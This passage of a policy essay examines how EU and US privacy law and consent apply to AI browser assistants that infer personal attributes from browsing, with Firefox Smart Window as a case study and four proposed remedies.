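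Their remedy would cover "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage someone's reputation, or are both hard to verify and used in important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference and why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and show that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, the person could challenge an unreasonable inference.

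The test would give sensible results for the invented week. Exam questions are a fair basis for guessing that someone studies nursing, but flights to Manila are a poor one for guessing their religion. The reliability test would rule out the income guesses in the advertising study.

One objection is that companies would set the standard. Few regulators could check thousands of inference types, and "acceptable" is a moral judgment they would disagree about. Another is that reliability is hard to prove. To show that it guesses religion accurately, a company must find out the religion of many people, which means collecting the data the rule is meant to protect.

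The proposal also helps the recruiter more than the nurse, because an inference can pass every test and still expose her. It would leave out much of what assistants do. For example, a memory about someone's holiday plans rarely feeds into an important decision, though it may later pass to a system that makes one.

Court rulings have narrowed the gap since 2019. The CRIF judgment confirmed that assessments are personal data, *SCHUFA* extended Article 22 to the firm that produces a score, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an explanation of the individual result. None of these rulings lets someone successfully challenge an inference merely by showing that it is poor, so that part of the proposal would still be new.

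### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. As of December 2026 it is not law, so the definitions above still apply.

The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, information would have been personal for an organisation only if that organisation could use it to identify someone. The CJEU had already accepted part of this idea in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025), which held that coded data might not be personal for a recipient who cannot trace them back to anyone.

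The change would have made little difference to an assistant with a login, because its maker knows whose account it is. It could have mattered a great deal to an analytics firm that receives page addresses and a user number from a browser extension, as Mixpanel did in the audit by Vekaria and colleagues. Such a firm might have said that it could not identify the user, and treated its inferences about them as outside the law.

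The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the new definition in a joint opinion of February 2026. The legal news site Lexgo describes the definition as a red line for them. A first compromise among the member states dropped several of the Commission's changes to the GDPR. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) but still called for the EU to reject the whole package.

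The member states settled their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position keeps the present definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), included a clause for cases in which a company passes coded data to a recipient who can reasonably work out whose data it is. A tracker that already has a cookie for the same person is such a recipient.

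The rules on special category data had a similar history. A draft leaked shortly before the proposal would have limited the stricter protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have undone *OT*. The Commission dropped this limit from the published version. According to a Council of the EU working paper, it instead proposed an exception that would let a company developing or operating AI process sensitive data that remained in its system, if the company did not aim to process such data and took suitable precautions.

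This exception would matter for browsing even though the list of sensitive topics would stay the same. Under *Meta*, a company's aim is irrelevant. Under the Commission's text, a company could say that it was looking for shopping interests, had a sensitivity filter, and picked up a few pages about illness by accident. That argument might well excuse the page titles, but would hardly excuse a stored memory about the illness, because the system has written the sensitive fact down. White describes the member states' version as allowing sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards. It is less clear how far that version would cover an assistant in everyday use.

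Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. The member states rejected the Commission's plan to make websites respect a tracking choice that people set once, for example in their browser. Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can begin only after that. EU leaders had asked for agreement on all the pending simplification packages by the end of 2026.

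### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so people's rights depend largely on where they live. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) defines personal information to include browsing and search history, and inferences drawn from such information "to create a profile about a consumer" that reflects preferences, characteristics, behaviour, attitudes or abilities. Californians therefore do not need a ruling like *Nowak* to establish that a memory counts as personal information.

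In Opinion 20-303 (2022), the state's Attorney General concluded that the right to know what a business has collected extends to inferences the business generated itself, provided it drew them from a type of information listed in the Act and used them to create a profile. A business that works out a full postcode to deliver a parcel and then discards it has not created a profile, but one that stores "Studies for nursing licence exam" to personalise later replies almost certainly has.

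An inference is covered whatever its source, even if it comes from public records that are not themselves covered. The Attorney General also said that a business must disclose its conclusions about a person, but not the algorithm that produced them. If it withholds an inference as a trade secret, it must justify the refusal.

The CCPA's right to delete is weaker than its right of access because it covers only information that a business collected *from* a person, while access covers information collected *about* them. A company could argue that it collected the browsing history from the nurse but produced the memory itself. If that argument succeeded, she could make the company delete the history but not the memory. Californians can also ask a business to correct inaccurate information, and the business may generally delete a disputed item instead of correcting it. Because the recruiter's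 label is false, the recruiter may have a clearer way to get it removed than the nurse, whose label is accurate.

The CCPA gives extra protection to "sensitive personal information", with a list that differs from the European one:

| Statement about the laptop's owner | EU special category data | California sensitive information |
|---|---|---|
| Is a nurse | No | No |
| Is on a temporary work visa | Not listed | Yes, as immigration status |
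| Comes from the Philippines | Probably, as ethnic origin | Probably, as ethnic origin |
| Is Catholic | Yes | Yes |
| Has trouble sleeping | Probably, as health data | Probably, as health data |

Californians can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive personal information to what its service needs. This right doesn't apply if the business handles the information without the purpose of inferring characteristics about the person. The right therefore depends on a purpose that EU judges ignore. A business whose assistant writes memories about its users would find it hard to deny having that purpose.

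California's rules on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They must notify people beforehand, explain the logic on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare in which a machine replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment. They exclude advertising. Earlier drafts covered profiling for behavioural advertising, but the state's privacy agency dropped them. An inferred visa status would fall under the rules if a lender's software used it to decide on a loan, but not if it only changed which advertisements the nurse saw.

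Colorado has the most specific rule on inferred attributes. Its privacy regulations define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions from personal data that a company uses to indicate someone's ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation or citizenship. The regulators' example is web browsing data, which is not sensitive in general but becomes sensitive once a company uses it to infer sexual orientation. The company usually needs consent. It doesn't if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person and the company uses the inference for nothing else, shares it with nobody, and deletes it within 24 hours. A guess that an assistant makes during one conversation could meet those conditions, but a guess saved to long-term memory could not, because it would be kept for more than 24 hours.

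### Federal Trade Commission orders

The main federal constraint is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its case closest to browsing was against Avast, which sold antivirus software and browser extensions that it said would protect people's privacy. Avast's subsidiary Jumpshot sold users' detailed browsing records to other companies. According to the FTC, the records revealed religious beliefs, health concerns, political leanings and financial status. In 2024 Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling browsing data from its products for advertising. It also had to delete the data it had passed to Jumpshot, along with any products or algorithms that Jumpshot had derived from that data.

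Several cases about location data dealt with inferences more directly. The FTC accused InMarket, a marketing firm, of sorting people by their movements into groups such as "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". In December 2024, it charged the data broker Gravy Analytics with unfairly selling inferences about people's health, politics and religion. The same month, it accused another broker, Mobilewalla, of building audiences of pregnant women from visits to pregnancy centres. All three companies accepted orders restricting their use or sale of location data.

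Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, agreed that the companies should not have sold precise location data without proper consent, but he dissented from the charges about sorting people by sensitive characteristics. In his view, which is close to Mainz's Inference Principle, the law limits how a company obtains data, not what it concludes from data it obtained lawfully. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, so the 2024 orders are a poor guide to how the agency would treat an assistant's memories. The orders also bind only the companies that accepted them.

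### What a user could obtain today

In the EU, anyone can ask an assistant's provider for their own data free of charge. The provider has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. Volunteers in the study by Dash and colleagues obtained their saved ChatGPT memories this way, so these requests can work for stored statements. Californians can make a similar request, and a business has 45 days to answer, or up to 90 with an extension.

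A general access request may produce only what the company thinks of as the user's data, such as chats and account details. It makes sense to ask specifically for every inference the system has made about the user, the pages or messages it came from, any confidence score, the advertising interests attached to the account, and the companies that received any of these. A Gemini user could ask for the "personalised insights" listed in Google's privacy notice. A ChatGPT user can ask for more than the summary in the settings, since the right of access has no exception for details left out of a summary.

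Some of this information will no longer exist. Firefox does not save the records that the model quoted as evidence, and under the GDPR a company should not keep data just to answer future requests. Former Atlas users can ask OpenAI for what remains of their browser memories, but if OpenAI deleted the page summaries on schedule, it has nothing left to explain those memories with.

Mozilla stores memories in a file on the user's own computer and says that it keeps nothing after processing, so a request to Mozilla might correctly return no memories. The user can open the file without making a legal request. It is less clear who is responsible for correcting it, because the GDPR exempts what people do for purely personal purposes but does not exempt a company that designed the software and ran the model on its server.

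The law is also untested on inferences that nobody has written down. A model given a month of someone's page titles could infer that she is a Filipino nurse on a temporary visa. Until it does, the provider has no record of that inference to disclose, because a right of access covers the data a company has, not the conclusions it could reach. If the model makes the inference while composing a reply, uses it to choose a money transfer service, and stores nothing, the nurse may see the recommendation but would probably receive nothing about herself in response to an access request. The processing still took place, and under *Meta* the prohibition in Article 9 does not depend on whether the company kept the result.

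Enforcement also differs. A European who receives an incomplete answer can complain to the national data protection authority or go to court. A Californian can complain to the state's privacy agency or the Attorney General, but the CCPA lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. The Attorney General's opinion on inferences does not bind the courts, so a company that disagreed with it could refuse a request and wait to see whether the state took action.

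## Consent to an inference the user never sees

Access, correction and erasure help people only after a company has drawn a conclusion about them. Consent is supposed to come earlier, and it can make the whole process legitimate. The philosopher and law professor Heidi Hurd called this power "moral magic" and observed that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party". In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) borrows her phrase and argues that most consent in privacy law is a fiction.

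Under the GDPR, consent must be informed, specific and freely given, and people must be able to withdraw it. All four conditions are harder to meet when people never see the inference, though some are affected more than others.

### Testing the four conditions

Suppose the nurse reads every word of the privacy notice and switches on an assistant's memory on the Sunday before the invented week begins. She knows that a model will read her page titles and write statements about her, but she doesn't know that by Thursday it will be able to write "is on a temporary work visa". Even a plainer notice couldn't warn her of that statement, because she hasn't yet visited the pages behind it and the company doesn't know which pages she will open. The most the company could honestly offer is a list of the kinds of statement its model may write, such as "occupation, but never religion", and the names of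 whoever will receive them.

To make consent specific, the EDPB asks for a separate opt-in for each purpose. But a purpose describes how an inference about the user will be used without specifying what the inference is. "Personalising replies" could cover thousands of inferences, from a taste for hiking to a diagnosis.

The requirement that consent be free is easier to meet. If the browser works just as well with memory turned off, nobody has forced the nurse to use it. But she can only accept or refuse the whole process. She might be happy for the assistant to know about her exam but not her visa, and she can't make that choice because she never sees the two statements.

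A user can also withdraw consent at any time by turning memory off. But people tend to withdraw consent when they discover something they dislike, and they can't react to an inference they never see. Turning memory off also doesn't take back conclusions the company has already shared.

### The limits of consent

In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) doubt that better notices can fix the problems with consent. They describe a "transparency paradox" in which a notice simple enough to understand leaves out the details that matter, while one that includes them would confuse even sophisticated users. They also make the stronger claim that even a perfect notice would fail, because companies keep finding uses for data that nobody anticipated when it was collected.

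Barocas and Nissenbaum add that other people's consent can make a refusal ineffective, which they call the "tyranny of the minority". Target looked at what the few customers who joined its baby shower registry bought, then guessed which other customers were pregnant by looking for the same purchases in their records. The more closely the people who consent resemble the whole population, the less a refusal protects the person who makes it. Mühlhoff later made the same point about Facebook users.

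Refusing can still prevent profiling in a browser. Target already had its customers' receipts, but a model that has learned a great deal about foreign-trained nurses can infer nothing about this one until someone gives it her page titles. She can refuse that, although if she consents, she can't control what the model infers.

Solove reaches a similar view for different reasons. In the United States, companies usually post a notice and treat anyone who keeps using the service as having agreed. Under the GDPR, consent requires an active step, such as ticking a box. He thinks both approaches fail, partly because data analysis is meant to find what is not obvious. He imagines a shopper who lets an online shop track her in return for a 10% discount. She isn't planning to look at anything embarrassing, so she sees no downside. To judge the bargain, she would have to predict everything she will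 look at later and what an algorithm will infer from it. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years and says he cannot confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell.

Misconceptions about privacy policies further weaken consent. Solove cites a Pew survey in which 52% of respondents wrongly believed that a privacy policy means the company keeps what it collects confidential.

Solove does not want to abolish consent, however. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he had already pointed out that the obvious alternative, having the law decide for people, takes away their choices even more directly. He later proposed treating most privacy consent as "murky", so that it gives a company only a weak licence to use data, subject to four duties. The company would have to obtain consent properly, respect reasonable expectations, put the person's interests first and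 avoid unreasonable risks. If an assistant learned of the nurse's visa while helping her find old pages, and then used that information to steer her towards an expensive loan, the company would probably breach at least two of these duties.

The duty to respect users' expectations has a weakness, because users come to expect what is common practice. Once every browser writes memories about its users, a company could argue that any reasonable user expects them.

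In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer agree that consent is currently an illusion, but criticise both the scholars who would abandon it and those who would tolerate its murkiness. They argue that most of the debate neither commits to a morally defensible theory of consent nor engages with plausible ways to make consent work in practice.

### Agreeing to a purpose

One reply is that people often agree to things without knowing how they will turn out. A patient consents to a blood test before anyone knows the result, and a client hands an accountant a box of receipts without knowing what the accountant will find. We still treat these agreements as valid. On this view, the nurse needs to understand what the company will do and why, not what it will conclude.

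According to Solove, the European Data Protection Board thinks people must at least be told the following before they consent: who controls the data, the purpose, the type of data, the right to withdraw and, where relevant, any automated decision-making. The list does not include what the company might infer about them. Solove calls the required information "rather rudimentary" because it leaves out the risk of harm.

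The blood test is a good example of consent to a purpose, but it comes with conditions that a browser memory may lack. The patient knows what sort of result to expect, since a test for iron will not reveal her religion. The doctor tells her the result and can't freely pass it to others. The software holds the result of an unseen inference, but the user is never shown it. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that by the time a patient or research subject signs a consent form, experts have already judged whether the risks are worth taking, so the signature is not the only protection.

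Consent to a purpose can cover an unseen inference if the purpose is narrow enough for the person to guess what kind of inference will follow. Agreeing to "remember what I shop for" plausibly covers a memory about comparing jeans, but "personalise my experience" tells the nurse almost nothing about whether a memory about her visa will follow. This argument therefore depends on how well people can foresee inferences, which researchers have tested.

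### Guessing what a model could infer

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 adults in the United States to judge what a language model could infer from short pieces of text. The researchers chose 32 synthetic online comments from the SynthPAI collection, each of which revealed one of eight attributes, such as age, occupation or place of birth. They did not study browsing. In one comment, the writer mentions getting more respect from people after turning 30 while "driving them around", from which a model can infer that the writer is a taxi driver.

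Each participant read four comments and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of the eight attributes. The researchers counted "likely" and "very likely" as a yes. Someone choosing at random among the five answers would spot the right attribute 40% of the time. Participants did so 48% of the time. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%, well below chance), which is the attribute most of the nurse's pages point to.

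A second score also gave credit for ruling out the seven attributes that a model could not infer. Participants averaged 0.58, against 0.40 for random answers. But answering "likely" every time, or "unlikely" every time, would have scored 0.50, so the gain is modest. Only 8% of participants found all four attributes, and 14% found none, about the share that random guessing would produce. Frequent chatbot users and better-educated people showed no sign of doing better.

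Next, the researchers told participants which attribute the comment gave away and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer it. They gave ChatGPT the same task and also tried Rescriber, a tool that finds and hides personal details in a message.

| Who rewrote the comment | Rewrites that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
| Participants | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Rescriber, replacing details with placeholders | 24% |
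| Rescriber, replacing details with vaguer words | 12% |

Rescriber's figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it found something to hide. Across all comments, its success rates would be about 19% and 9%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its developers built it to remove explicit details such as names, not clues.

Participants usually paraphrased, which tended to leave the clue in place. One changed "driving them around" to "gave them rides", and the model still inferred a taxi driver. In a sample of 124 rewrites, 37% of the paraphrases succeeded, compared with 63% of the rewrites that deleted the clue and 71% of those that made the text vaguer. The researchers picked successes and failures in roughly equal numbers, so these figures are useful for comparing methods but overstate how often each one works.

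The participants were judging invented comments about other people, which may have made them careless. But they knew that each comment revealed something about its writer, which people rarely look for in daily life, and when they rewrote the comments, they knew what to hide. A page about extending a visa is a more obvious clue than a remark about driving, so people might foresee more of what a single page title reveals. They would probably foresee less of what a month of titles reveals together, but nobody appears to have tested either. People also can't reword a title. The nearest equivalent is to open the page in a private window, which Firefox excludes from its memories, but that requires foreseeing the inference before opening the page.

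### Reactions to seeing the inferences

People's reactions after they see an inference are weaker evidence about consent, but they indicate what people would have agreed to. Monteiro and colleagues studied 18 ChatGPT users, who were mostly curious about what the tool had inferred. The users rated themselves 4.33 out of 5 for "interested" and 1.67 for "upset", but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

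Participants disliked wrong inferences, and also accurate ones that didn't fit their reason for sharing the material. They considered 166 of the 215 inferences accurate, but thought 23 of those were not useful for the system to know. One used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Another found acting listed as an interest after brainstorming about it for a business course. Of the 18 participants, 17 found at least one inference that went too far.

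These participants had agreed to ChatGPT's terms, and some thought that settled the question of consent. One said, "I've basically, like, consented and signed away that violation." Monteiro and colleagues likewise think consent explains why people trusted ChatGPT's maker more than advertisers, since people had chosen to give their messages only to ChatGPT's maker. This supports the idea that people consent to a particular purpose. But most still objected to how the system could have drawn its conclusions from the messages they had agreed to share.

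The participants were Americans, mostly young and very familiar with AI. They had also agreed to upload their chat histories to a research tool, which more private people might refuse to do. They chose half of the inferences they rated, and the tool chose the rest because they were sensitive. The tool made the inferences itself, so they don't show what ChatGPT had concluded.

In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Simón and Wilson (2026) ran a larger demonstration with 262 people. Participants spent at least five minutes on a simulated social network where every other user was a bot. They wrote and liked posts and filled in a profile. So that people would behave naturally, the researchers at first said only that they were testing a new platform. Afterwards, they explained that an AI model could infer personal traits from this activity and asked whether participants wanted a report on themselves.

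The design is unusual because the researchers asked for consent after they had collected the data but before the model drew any conclusions. About one person in six refused, and 218 received a report. Some of those who refused may simply have wanted to finish sooner, since the report came with extra questions. Even so, a substantial minority turned down profiling when they could still prevent it.

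The reports matched the participants' recorded sex 78% of the time and their age group 43% of the time. Some said they were impressed, and others said they were "freaked out". In the final survey, 56.7% expected to think more carefully about what they did online, but Yu and colleagues did not check later whether they had.

Researchers have also shown people the pages where Google and Facebook list the interests they infer for advertising. According to a summary of this work by Monteiro and colleagues, people were often surprised by the entries and found them both useful and creepy, and some used the pages to change their profiles. An earlier study found that seeing a privacy dashboard made people less concerned. The dashboard would have made their consent better informed if they had feared worse, but not if a tidy settings page is reassuring whatever it contains.

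### What Firefox asked its users

In March 2026, a reviewer for OMG! Ubuntu (2026) tried Smart Window in a test version of Firefox 149. The reviewer expected the list of memories to show what the assistant had learned since they turned it on, but it included searches and website visits from long before. Firefox had used this older history without telling the reviewer first, which the review describes as the creepiest part of Smart Window. According to the review, Mozilla said this was a mistake and that it would change the setup so that memories drew only on activity after the user opted in.

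The reviewer also wrote that about a year of searches had gone to an AI model. That is probably too high, because Mozilla's documented limit for the first run is 60 days. But the basic complaint was right, because Mozilla's code for the first run counted back a fixed number of days instead of starting from when the user agreed.

Mozilla changed the setup. *I Tried Firefox Smart Window, and It Won Me Over a Little* (Rudra, 2026) describes a late-May test of Firefox 151, in which the setup screen had options for what Smart Window could learn from. Two of them, "Chats in Smart Window" and "Browsing activity across Firefox", were already ticked.

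The promised limit is harder to find. Mozilla's help page from the same period still lists up to 60 days of earlier browsing as a source for the first memories. A later page, *Get started with Smart Window*, describes learning as something the user turns on, but adds that memories can come from "anything stored in your browser history". Mozilla's privacy notice includes websites the user has visited, even in ordinary windows, and sets no starting date. So Mozilla now asks first, but consent still appears to cover earlier browsing, which neither label that Rudra quotes mentions.

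The ticked boxes will matter more as Smart Window reaches Europe, because under the GDPR a box that the company has ticked in advance does not count as consent. The newer help page adds France from Firefox 155. *What's new in Smart Window*, a post by the Mozilla employee bkidane, also mentions plans for the UK and Germany.

Mozilla may not need consent for the memories Firefox infers from browsing. Its notice gives two legal bases for creating memories. Mozilla relies on consent when someone asks Smart Window to remember something or deliberately gives it information. It also lists a legitimate interest in offering extra features and a more personalised experience, which requires no agreement. The notice does not match each basis to a kind of memory. But a person who opens a page about Manila flights has neither asked for a memory nor deliberately supplied information for one, so memories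 inferred from browsing presumably rest on legitimate interest.

That is defensible, given how little anyone can know in advance about an inference. But it relies heavily on the sensitivity filter, because legitimate interest alone cannot justify processing special category data. The line between ordinary and sensitive memories is thin. In Mozilla's own example of an ordinary memory, the assistant may infer an interest in veganism after searches for vegan restaurants and questions about vegan food. For some people veganism is a philosophical belief, which is also special category data under the GDPR.

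Mozilla's *Smart Window Terms of Use* (2026) require people to accept both the terms and the notice before they can enable Smart Window. They can still turn learning off afterwards, and ordinary Firefox windows work without Smart Window, so their consent is reasonably free.

Firefox does slightly better on specificity than it used to. During development, Mozilla replaced a single "learn from your activity" switch with separate controls for chats and browsing. It decided not to carry over the old setting, so early testers who had turned learning off may have had to turn it off again. The two controls divide memories by source, so users can't let Firefox learn about their hobbies but not their job.

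Consent is weakest when a user tries to withdraw it. Turning off both controls stops Firefox from creating new memories, but the assistant keeps using the old ones. Someone reported this as a bug because the memories icon stayed on. Mozilla closed the report without a change, explaining that the controls govern whether Firefox creates memories, not whether the assistant uses them. The help page explains this and tells people to delete their memories as well. But someone who unticks "Learn from browsing activity" probably thinks the assistant will stop using their existing memories too.

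### Four remedies

The remedies below act at different points, and each one works differently for the nurse, the recruiter and the flatmates.

| Remedy | Nurse | Recruiter | Flatmates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each inference with its evidence | Finds the visa memory and can delete it | Sees which pages misled the model | Can read about one another |
| Ask before storing | Can refuse, though the model has already drawn the conclusion | Can reject "is a nurse" | Whoever is at the keyboard answers for all three |
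| Limit who receives it | Lenders and advertisers never learn of the visa | The error remains but does less damage | No protection from one another |
| Bar some inferences | The model never writes the visa memory | The model can still write "is a nurse" | Less for anyone to find |

#### Showing the inference

The most direct way to address an unseen inference is to show it to the user. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, seeing the messages behind each inference helped participants tell whether the tool had misread a real remark or made something up, and then decide whether to correct the inference or restrict its use. But showing this evidence requires the system to store it, and someone could steal it.

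When Firefox uses memories in a reply, an icon below the reply opens a list of them, and the user can delete any of them or ask for the reply again without memories. Mozilla wanted this list to open automatically the first time so that people would learn it existed. In Mozilla's *Memories Applied Callout / Memories used menu does not auto open* (2026), a tester reported that it did not, and Mozilla fixed the problem in Firefox 150. The list includes only memories used in a reply, so users have to open the settings to see a stored memory that never matches a question.

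Mozilla could show people a few sample memories before asking whether they want to turn the feature on. Their earlier browsing is already available at that point, so a small model on their own computer could draft the memories from it. People would learn far more from ten real statements about themselves than from a privacy notice. The small model would write poorer memories than a large one on a server, though, and the preview could only suggest what next month's browsing might reveal.

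But showing an inference on screen reveals it to anyone looking. Mozilla's newer help page warns that people who share a device may see each other's chats and memories. A flatmate who borrows the laptop to look up a recipe could open the list under the assistant's reply, or read a reply that mentions Manila. For a teenager on a family computer, a line about their sexuality could be dangerous. Showing the evidence as well makes this worse, because the inference becomes harder to deny.

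A password on the list of inferences or separate accounts on the laptop would help, but only if people set them up before they know there is something to protect. A password also makes the list slightly harder for its owner to check, so the owner may be less likely to see the inferences.

Seeing an inference about oneself can hurt, even in private. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study read a statement about how she had persevered through caregiving and heavy coursework, and it brought back the struggles of that time.

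#### Asking before storing

Monteiro and colleagues suggest letting people accept or reject each new inference before the system reuses it. People can then consent to something specific, because they read the inference itself. But the system has already made the inference by then, so they can consent only to the system keeping it.

The main drawback of asking about each memory is the number of questions. Firefox may update memories after 30 new pages. Someone who opens 100 pages a day could trigger three updates a day, and if each produced three memories, they would face about 60 questions a week from one program. Solove uses the term "consent fatigue" for the way people consider each request less as they get more of them. Corren, writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that regulators should count this burden on individuals as they already count the burden of regulation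 on firms. The one person in six who refused a report in *The Neighborhood* was answering a single question, and people would probably take less care over the sixtieth. A weekly list would be easier to manage, but the system would have to hold the statements unused until the person read it.

Even when a user rejects a proposed memory such as "is on a temporary work visa", the system has to record the rejection to avoid asking again. That record reveals almost as much as the memory would have.

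#### Limiting who receives it

When a company asks people for consent, it can tell them who will receive a model's conclusions, even though they can't know in advance what the model will conclude. One answer covers every later inference, so people don't have to predict the inferences or answer a new request for each one.

It also fits what people seem to want. Monteiro and colleagues' participants were more comfortable with inferences about their interests than about their relationships, and less comfortable with outside recipients having either. On the five-point scale, their comfort with inferred interests was 4.17 for the chatbot's maker and 2.89 for advertisers. For inferred relationships, the figures were 3.11 and 2.09. The questionnaire always paired a recipient with a use, so the gap may reflect dislike of advertising as much as distrust of advertisers. The third recipient was third-party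 tools that act on a person's behalf, which about half the participants found hard to picture. Those who could picture them wanted to approve each action, which would bring back the flood of questions.

Mozilla promises not to sell data, but memories can still reach other companies. When someone asks Smart Window a question, Mozilla forwards the relevant memories to the company whose model writes the answer, though that company sees Mozilla's network address instead of the user's. If the assistant turns the question into a web search, it may include memories in the query sent to the search engine. Strictly limiting who receives memories would mean withholding them from both the model's provider and the search engine, which would remove most of their usefulness.

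#### Barring some inferences

The last remedy is for a company or the law to rule out certain inferences, whatever the user has agreed to. Barocas and Nissenbaum point toward this remedy when they ask which choices anyone may legitimately offer people, and Solove's duties would have a similar effect in the worst cases. Of the four remedies, only this one protects people who never read a notice or open the settings. It also leaves less for others to read on a shared laptop.

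A blanket ban on remembering certain topics would deny some people help they would have wanted. A person with diabetes may be glad of an assistant that stops suggesting desserts, and the ban would make that choice for them. A list of banned topics also can't fully prevent harmless memories from adding up to a forbidden one.

Much of this drawback disappears if the ban covers only inferred statements, not ones users disclose. The person with diabetes can tell the assistant about it, and the nurse can mention her visa if she wants help renewing it. Her flatmates could still read about the visa on the shared laptop, but she would know the information was there.
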